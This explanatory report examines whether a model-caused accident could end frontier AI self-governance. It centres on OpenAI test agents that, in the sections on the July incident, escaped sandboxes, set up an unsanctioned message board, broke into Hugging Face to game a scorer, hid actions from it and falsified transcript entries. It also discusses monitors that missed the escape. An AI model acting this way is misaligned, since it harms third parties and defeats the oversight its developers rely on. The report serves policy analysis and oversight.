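# Whether a model-caused accident would end industry self-governance of frontier AI

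## What self-governance means here, and what would count as its end

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and a small number of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In the United States, these companies have mostly written their own safety rules, tested their own models against them and decided for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release. Many people expect a serious accident to discredit this arrangement and push governments to take over the release decision. Direct evidence on this came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone telling them to. Whether such an event ends self-governance depends a good deal on what counts as regulation, which can mean anything from a duty to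 file a report to a power to keep a model off the market.

### The terms

Self-governance means that developers write, apply and judge their own safety rules, with no public body able to refuse or stop a model. The lack of an outside veto is central to this definition, because many regulated industries also write their own technical standards. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and noted that the US Food and Drug Administration can recall a medical device that contains AI, demand changes to its label or withdraw permission to sell it. No institution had comparable power over a frontier model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models before release, needed the developer's consent to test and could not block a model it thought unsafe. Rost's scores for the six arrangements are one analyst's judgement,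 but these points concern legal powers and can be checked.

A voluntary safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and the developer can change it. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

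A model-caused accident is harm or unauthorised access that results from a model doing something no person directed it to do. Misuse is harm that a person causes by deliberately using a model for a harmful end. Suppose a company asks a model to finish a batch of software tests overnight. One test needs a file on a supplier's server, so the model guesses the supplier's password and copies the file. This is a model-caused accident because nobody asked the model to do that. Now suppose a thief tells the same model that he is running an authorised security drill, and has it guess the same password so that he can sell the supplier's customer records. This is misuse because a person chose the harm, even though the technical steps are nearly identical.

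Real incidents may involve both misuse and accident. If the thief aims the model at the supplier and the model then breaks into a hospital on the same network, unprompted, the theft is misuse and the hospital break-in is a model-caused accident. Public debate will probably blur the distinction, because a thief is easier to blame than the company that trained the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concern what users or thieves might do with a model, while a separate threshold concerns sabotage that an AI system might itself carry out.

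### American arrangements before July 2026

In the first half of 2026 these frameworks were the main check on frontier models in the United States, and the companies that wrote them decided how strict they were. California had begun to require large developers to publish a framework and report certain incidents, but, as Rost observes, the state gained no authority over release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it first confirmed that the risk had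 changed and publicly acknowledged the adjustment.

A company that writes its own framework is free to change it, as Anthropic did on 24 February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. It dropped that pledge and now commits to delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

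In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its capability thresholds had proved too ambiguous to support a strong public case for joint action, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards planned for later models. The policy rests mainly on a collective action problem, in which a careful developer that stops while others continue may leave the least careful ones in front.

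The old pledge was weaker than many readers had supposed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, points to a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund came to think an open retreat was better than a promise the company would not keep, but they worried that other developers would treat it as an excuse, and they noted that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework". For the definition of self-governance, who made the change matters more than its merits. Under Anthropic's rules, the board approves changes to the policy in consultation with a company trust, and no public body had any say. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July. In the first of them,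 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it did not commit to doing so.

Other developers moved in the same direction. Days before the Hugging Face intrusion, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The institute campaigns for far stricter control of AI, and several of its reviewers share its concerns.

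*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments. When a developer published its own account of a revision, readers of that account could not have identified 64% of the material changes on a strict test, or 30% on a lenient one. Language models did much of the coding of the changes and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution, but weakening still predominated when different models recoded a sample.

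The federal government left all this in place. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the signing followed the abrupt postponement of a nearly identical draft in late May. Trump told agencies to build a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models, and he put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". He also told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before passing them to other trusted partners. The order gives the government no power to reject a model it has accessed, and section 3(c) disclaims any authority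 for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In section 4 Trump directed the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which addresses misuse, but the order has no provision for a break-in that no person directed.

### Five possible replacements

Governments could put several things in the place of self-governance, or on top of it. The table orders them roughly by strength.

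| Replacement | What a public authority gains | Effect on self-governance |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and audit duties | Notice of defined safety events within a set time, and an outside check on whether the developer follows its rules | Constrains it |
| Emergency orders | Power to suspend or restrict a model after a finding of imminent danger | Constrains it |
| Pre-deployment approval | Power to keep a model off the market until the authority has reviewed and cleared it | Ends it |
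| Licensing | Power to bar a company from developing or operating certain models without a permit, and to revoke the permit | Ends it |
| Standalone regulator | An agency whose main task is AI, with its own powers to make and enforce rules | Depends on those powers |

Under reporting and audit duties, the developer may face embarrassment or a fine, but it still decides whether its model is safe enough. OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, published in June 2026, included a mandatory government evaluation before release. This is an audit duty on the scale above, though it sounds like approval. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security + Technology, that the evaluator could not block the model and that the developer could go ahead if the evaluation ran past its deadline. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, belongs with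 approval because it would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

A public body's power to suspend a model in an emergency counts here as a constraint on self-governance rather than its end, because the power is exceptional. Before every release, the developer still judges its own model by its own rules, and that judgement stands unless an official finds imminent danger, usually after something has already gone wrong. This is a hard case because a body that can suspend a model can "stop" it, so on a strict reading of the definition, self-governance would end as soon as such a power existed.

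Approval reverses this default by barring a model's release until the authority has cleared it. Licensing goes further because it applies to the company and can cover a model's development as well as its release, so a developer that loses its license may lose its whole frontier business. Either power can be weak in practice. A House bill of November 2026, described by the trade publication MeriTalk, would require a government review before release but let developers proceed if the reviewers missed their deadline. A regulator may also let a company's own staff certify that a product meets public rules, an arrangement known as delegated certification. How much control an approval regime gives the government therefore depends partly on who makes the day-to-day judgments.

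A standalone regulator differs from the other four measures because it concerns who acts. It would end self-governance only if it had the power to approve or license. If Congress created an AI agency only to collect incident reports, self-governance would continue. Congress could also end self-governance without a new agency, by giving licensing power to an existing department. The regulator comes last because creating an agency with its own staff and rule-making power requires the most from a legislature, but it can be combined with any of the other measures.

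### The argument under test

Writers on AI policy use the term "warning shot" for an incident too small to be a catastrophe but serious enough to reveal the risk of one. Many researchers expect that such incidents will be necessary before stricter and costlier rules become politically possible, according to Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Applied to a model-caused accident, the reasoning needs four premises:

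1. The developer controlled the cause of the accident.
2. The developer's framework had the purpose of preventing that kind of event.
3. The public learns of the accident and of these two facts about it.
4. Lawmakers have the will to act and a workable replacement to enact.

Together, these premises should imply that lawmakers take release decisions away from developers. The premise about lawmakers is separate because discrediting self-governance doesn't by itself change the law. An arrangement that nobody trusts can last for years if no replacement is ready.

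Misuse gives weaker support to the premise that developers have failed to control their own systems. When a thief directs the model, a second party has chosen the harm, and the obvious response is to catch the thief, which is what Trump asked of the Attorney General in June. The developer still bears some responsibility because it designed the safeguards that the thief got around, but it can present itself as a fellow victim and offer better filters and tighter access as the remedy. In a model-caused accident, no second party has chosen the harm. The company trained the model, and if the accident happened in a test, it also chose the task and built the enclosure. Control is more divided with a customer's agent, because the customer set the task and granted the permissions. Misuse might still lead to mandatory approval through fears about weapons and national security, but the argument would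 then be that the capability is too dangerous to leave to the market. That argument would not need to show a failure of control by developers.

The premise about the framework's purpose is open to doubt, because developers wrote their frameworks to address catastrophes. Anthropic's sabotage threshold concerns acts that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe, and a break-in at one supplier falls far short of that. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed cybersecurity among the capabilities that triggered safeguards, but listed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards only as topics for research. Models at the "High" capability level needed safeguards before release, and only those at the "Critical" level also needed them during development. After an accident in testing, a developer might therefore truthfully say that its framework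 had not failed, since it never covered the event. Critics would reply that such a large gap is itself a reason for outside rules, and they may well be right, but that is different from accusing the developer of breaking a promise.

An accident that stays inside the developer's own systems may also never become public, because the developer holds most of the evidence about its model's behaviour. An accident that harms someone outside the company probably will become public.

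To be a workable replacement for self-governance, an approval or licensing law needs a test that a model can pass or fail. Khan finds no agreed method for measuring loss of control, meaning a model's escape from human direction, and argues that a mandatory evaluation would be only as binding as the staff and tools of the agency running it allow. Khan rates published disclosures as the part of OpenAI's blueprint that Congress could enact most easily, because templates already exist. This suggests that even a determined legislature might respond to an accident with reporting requirements.

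The opposing argument is that an accident would show that voluntary practice was poor and should improve rather than end. Mengesha argues that developers plan for prevention but neglect what happens when it fails, and suggests that transparency about their response plans, without legal commitment, may be enough to improve coordination substantially. Defenders of self-governance can add that the developer has the logs and the engineers, and that it can rewrite a framework in weeks, while Congress takes years to legislate. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026, which supports the point about speed, although the first of these removed the pause pledge. Mengesha's remedy is a registry of response plans that a public authority would maintain, so it is not purely voluntary.

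Some developers themselves doubt this view. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulatory input. Anthropic wrote in its February policy that the best course is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers. Whether a better voluntary framework would help after an accident therefore depends largely on why the accident happened. If engineers did not know that a model would behave in a certain way, sharing the lesson may prevent a repeat. If they knew of the danger and pressed on because a rival was close behind, the new framework would be subject to the same pressure as the old one.

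## The OpenAI agents' intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026

The intrusion grew out of a routine test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran the models as agents inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct internet access. It also left off some of the safeguards in its public products to measure the most the models could do. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never planned to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. OpenAI published most of the dates in a technical report on 26 August 2026.

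### First signs and a partial repair

The sandboxes shared one service, an internal store from which agents could install software packages. On 12 May an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed for its task, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload the file. Agents that found such notes added their own, and within days they were using the store as a message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. By 26 May some of these agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet.

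OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its summary for general readers, that an internal team had noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board in late May. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or what it meant.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the store. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. They saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. It ran for another week, until heavy traffic from the agents knocked the store offline late on 4 July.

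That outage led to a second investigation, in which responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the store. OpenAI shut the store down, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it knew about and had a rebuilt version running by 6 July. The rebuild also wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI did not yet understand that its models were coordinating with each other and looking for ways out. It resumed the cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early on 8 July.

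### The intrusion and its discovery

Later that day an agent started a new message board on the rebuilt store. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to the report of an outside inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them. On 11 July agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and in less than 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups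 of machines.

Hugging Face cut off the OpenAI agents on 13 July. By then, according to OpenAI, the agents had run code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also taken credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, private network and internal messaging, and copied private test data, some of it into public datasets. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the change never went live. The agents also entered four accounts on other services and took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The intrusion seriously compromised one company's systems but was far smaller than the catastrophes that developers' frameworks address.

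The agents gained nothing from the intrusion, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to defeat. They had read about that check in a paper on ExploitGym.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not recognise its own agents in the announcement, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity inside its network, where agents had by then gained administrator control of a research cluster. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them, which it had already done. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identified this exchange as the moment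 when OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and OpenAI's own alert came six days after the intrusion had ended. That alert concerned a separate break-in at OpenAI, so the company might have taken longer to make the connection if the agents had not also broken into its network. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the first public disclosure of the message board to 5 August, when OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference, more than two months after its staff had first seen the board.

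### Missed warnings and missing monitors

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The 27 June alert is the hardest to excuse, because the responders had already identified the right test and seen what the agents were doing with the store. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

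OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces as it works. These would probably have helped, but OpenAI did not run them on these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says this was because the company had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, mainly internal use of its best models and its largest training runs. It had ranked a hacking test with reduced safeguards below these.

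After the incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring and replayed the agents' recorded activity through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is weak evidence about the next escape, because a system built after a known accident is likely to do well when tested on it. A separate incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

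### Whether the Preparedness Framework applied

OpenAI had no plan to release the research model, so the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework requires before release mostly didn't apply. OpenAI requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", only at the "Critical" level. The obvious way to bring the model under the framework was therefore to classify it as Critical.

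Several outside experts thought OpenAI should have classified the research model as Critical. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, reported that a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the research model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, agreed that it met them on a plain reading. But he pointed out that the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical. On 1 September,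 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a different model, Astra, as the first the company had designated Critical, which implies that it had never given the research model that designation.

OpenAI's rules on internal use provided a second possible route. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, noted that a High rating in cybersecurity probably triggers safeguards against misalignment (behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions) when OpenAI uses a model internally on a large scale. Nolan recounts that OpenAI had argued in February that this clause required safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Johnson replied in July that the agents at Hugging Face plainly had it. OpenAI could answer that only a few of its staff used the research model, but its July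 tests launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. It is unclear whether a test of that size counts as large-scale use.

For self-governance, it matters more that nobody outside OpenAI could settle the question. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argued before the incident that the framework guaranteed no particular precaution, and the dispute gives that argument some support. In August OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. A legal rule requiring approval before release could have had a similar gap, because OpenAI was never going to release the model that did most of the damage.

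### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI stopped a good deal of work after 20 July, including some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The table lists the pauses that OpenAI described in its technical report and in *Pacing model development*.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym tests | 20 July | Open-ended |
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the discovery | OpenAI cleared them one by one; many Astra runs were still waiting on 18 August |
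| All training and use of the research model and its derivatives | 25 July | Open-ended; OpenAI locked the model away |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Before 18 August | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Before 18 August | Still on hold on 26 August |

Defenders of self-governance can fairly cite this list. OpenAI acted within days, accepted delays to its most valuable work, and estimated that the new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. It is less clear how much of this was a response to the accident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also found that Astra might be Critical, which would have called for stronger safeguards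 even without an accident.

OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart and who would advise it on the risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed.

OpenAI paused again after the model escaped on 20 September. It halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's later statement. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that training resumed on 1 October. By the time OpenAI published the statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November, it had decided to train its frontier models without live internet access until its safeguards improved. The July repairs had not prevented a second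 escape, although OpenAI caught this one within minutes.

### The METR and Redwood Research inquiry

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, to study what its agents had done, and reached an agreement with them on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI asked them back twice to look at more data, and they worked there for six days in total. The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI also set the period to be studied as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later.

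The three investigators worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the agents' reasoning, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had closed off access to it. The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. They took no other payment.

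Wijk and colleagues estimated that the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. Each agent was allowed to use only one specified flaw in its assigned target and was told that any other approach would fail. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack was taking off joined in. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, although OpenAI had first explained the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers. Many also seemed inclined to help their peers. When agents tried to conceal what they had done, they were mostly trying to hide it from the scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt,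 2026), a shorter account of the findings, adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The test's design contributed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets may be impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

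The researchers acknowledged that their AI analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. A small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. These questions are central to judging self-governance, and the public still depends largely on OpenAI's account for answers.

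OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It cut some background on how it had trained the main model and limited direct quotes from the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report marked a cut. The researchers also revised emphasis and tone after hearing from the company. They explained in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with developers and that they did not want to discourage others from inviting investigators. They wrote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" in drafting and redaction, but they stood by their findings.

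Critics argue that an inquiry on these terms was not fully independent. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report syndicated in The Indian Express, said that OpenAI had dictated the terms. In it, Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood itself, said that the inquiry had covered a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI employee, argued that trade secrets do not justify such limits, since outside assessors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported the researchers' own concern that relying on OpenAI's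 credits could weaken their analysis. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) described the limits of the inquiry as more alarming than its findings.

The participants put more weight on the access OpenAI gave. It supplied over a thousand unredacted transcripts during a live investigation, raised the researchers' computing limits at their request and published its own report the same day. Greenblatt called this "an excellent precedent", and OpenAI used similar words. The two views are compatible. The researchers corrected OpenAI's account of the motive and published details unflattering to the company, so they were hardly speaking for it. But they were there at OpenAI's invitation and could answer only the questions in the agreement, and another developer could decline to invite anyone.

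METR had already proposed a fuller kind of inquiry in late July, which The Decoder summarised in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Developers would keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. Investigators would establish what the agents did, under which safeguards, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. They would then trace the behaviour to its causes in training, which would require running the models involved and examining the training data. METR had some reason to expect further cases, because in May it had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. The July inquiry met the proposal only in part, since it did not cover how the behaviour arose in training,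 whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have gone further. The proposal is also voluntary, so a developer could refuse.

### Was it a model-caused accident?

Nobody disputes that the access was unauthorised, so whether the incident meets the definition depends on whether any person directed it. The instructions assigned each agent a target and a specified flaw in it, and no person told any agent to attack Hugging Face. Some agents followed orders from other agents. OpenAI described one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. The definition also does not require any intent to do damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who worked on its review of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

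A reasonable objection to this classification is that the agents did much what OpenAI had prepared them to do, so calling the result an accident of the model's behaviour excuses the people responsible. People at OpenAI chose an offensive task, turned off safeguards, trained the model to persist and gave it problems it could not solve. Staff then let the test continue after the June alert.

But preparing a model for one kind of action is not the same as directing it to take another. Suppose a customer asks a locksmith to open a safe in a workshop, and the locksmith gives up and breaks into the bank next door. The customer may have been reckless in choosing this locksmith and leaving the workshop door open, but did not ask him to break into the bank. The objection is about blame, and it supports the case against self-governance because it shows how much of the cause OpenAI controlled. OpenAI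 more or less accepts this. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported the company's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security.

The objection is stronger as a warning against generalising from a hacking test to ordinary products. OpenAI found that the tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran the same test with the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product. If that holds up outside OpenAI's own experiments, customers face a much smaller risk than the July events suggest. But the offensive task cannot explain everything, because two incidents in May involved agents that had not been asked to hack anything. On 8 May an agent tried to break into the package store because it could not open some links in a spreadsheet exercise, and the file that another agent asked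 for on 12 May was a protein database.

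## How developers described the incidents: attack, test error or misaligned model

After an accident, the developer usually gives the first detailed account of the cause, and lawmakers and journalists start from that account. Some critics suspect that developers will present a malfunction as misuse to shift blame to a user or a hacker. Between July and September 2026, four developers acknowledged that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, so their explanations can be compared.

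### What a developer gains by blaming misuse

Describing an incident as misuse lets a developer blame someone outside the company, and it can also help in court. In many American states, a manufacturer can reduce or escape liability by showing that the injured person used the product in a way the company could not reasonably have foreseen. This defence is hard to apply when a model breaks into a stranger's computers unprompted, because the victim was not using the product.

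Reporting laws create a third incentive because they cover only the events they define. A law that requires a report when a developer loses control of a model may not cover a fraud that a customer commits with the model's help. The developer then has a reason to classify an ambiguous event as fraud. Lawmakers could define reportable events differently, so the strength of this incentive depends on the law's wording.

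Developers also have sales and share offerings to protect. A bank that buys an AI agent can control which employees use it, but it cannot easily protect itself against an agent that exceeds its instructions. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst quoted in Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026), thought the test breaches had eroded trust in frontier models and made security more important to companies choosing a supplier. The timing was awkward for OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington a week after the disclosure to press for a quick rollout of the company's latest model. Meta launched its first coding agent the same week news of its own breach came out.

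Finally, describing an incident as misuse lets the developer appear as a defender. Developers regularly publish reports on how they caught people abusing their models. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) said that one such report from Google framed the company as "the victim and the hero", and that this was not unusual.

### Pressures in the other direction

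Victims can publish their own evidence. Hugging Face published a long technical account of the intrusion on 27 July, and OpenAI added some details to its own post the next day. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the victim's 23 pages with the developer's short update. Hugging Face's logs covered some 17,600 actions by the agents, so OpenAI could hardly have blamed the attack on a human gang. But a victim can describe only what reached its own servers. Hugging Face did not name the software through which the agents had left OpenAI's network, and the public learned from OpenAI about the missed warnings of May and June. Victims' evidence is also of little use if they never notice the intrusion or stay silent.

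Admitting a fault early may also help a developer keep the trust of customers and officials. Omissions that emerge later can do more harm than the accident, as the driverless-car company Cruise found after a crash in 2023. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that some observers praised OpenAI for its frankness in July. But David Krueger, who founded the advocacy group Evitable, said, "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it."

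A developer may benefit from the publicity. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Lawfare, 2026), the legal scholar Klonick argued that OpenAI's apology also served as an advertisement. In her reading, OpenAI described models so capable that they broke out of containment, when it could have described a company that switched off safeguards and built a weak enclosure. OpenAI also enrolled Hugging Face in its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models' cyber capabilities. Klonick did not accuse OpenAI of staging the breach, but she worried that lawmakers who accepted OpenAI's description would focus on kill switches and neglect audits, liability and security standards for testing.

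The reply to Klonick is that the incident did OpenAI considerable harm. The Verge said it had exposed the company to legal, regulatory and reputational scrutiny. It had also helped a Chinese competitor, whose model Hugging Face used against the attack after Anthropic's models refused much of the work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, added that a simple mistake in setting up the sandbox could not explain the incident, because the model kept finding new ways out as OpenAI repaired the sandbox.

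OpenAI's August report gives each side some support. The agents were back on the internet within two days of the July rebuild, which favours Mowshowitz, but staff had let the test continue after an alert, which favours Klonick. OpenAI's July account did not exaggerate the attack, which its later account described as larger and better coordinated.

### OpenAI's accounts of 21 July and 26 August

OpenAI published its first account a day after it connected its agents to the breach. In the headline, it announced a partnership with Hugging Face to address a "security incident during model evaluation". In the text, OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities".

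The company said that its own models had carried out the attack, and it did not blame misuse. It said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test but did not call them misaligned, and it mentioned alignment only as one of the things it needed to improve. Its main lesson was that security and safety must keep pace with capabilities, and it ended by inviting defenders to apply for access to its models.

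Directly after explaining how a model had found a way to run code on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI misleadingly wrote that its own security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Many readers would have thought OpenAI had caught the attack, but its later alert concerned its own network. On 28 July, OpenAI clarified a different point, explaining that the "pre-release model" in its first account was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

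By 26 August, OpenAI's explanation had changed considerably. It now wrote that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and identified four patterns behind them: cheating for a better score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. It traced part of this to its own training, saying that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had then reinforced them. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it "should never have occurred".

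Some of the July framing remained. In a passage of the technical report quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI called the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape". The shorter account ended with a warning that other people might deliberately misuse such models and that defenders should prepare for AI-enabled attackers. OpenAI presented misuse as a future danger, not as the explanation for what happened in July.

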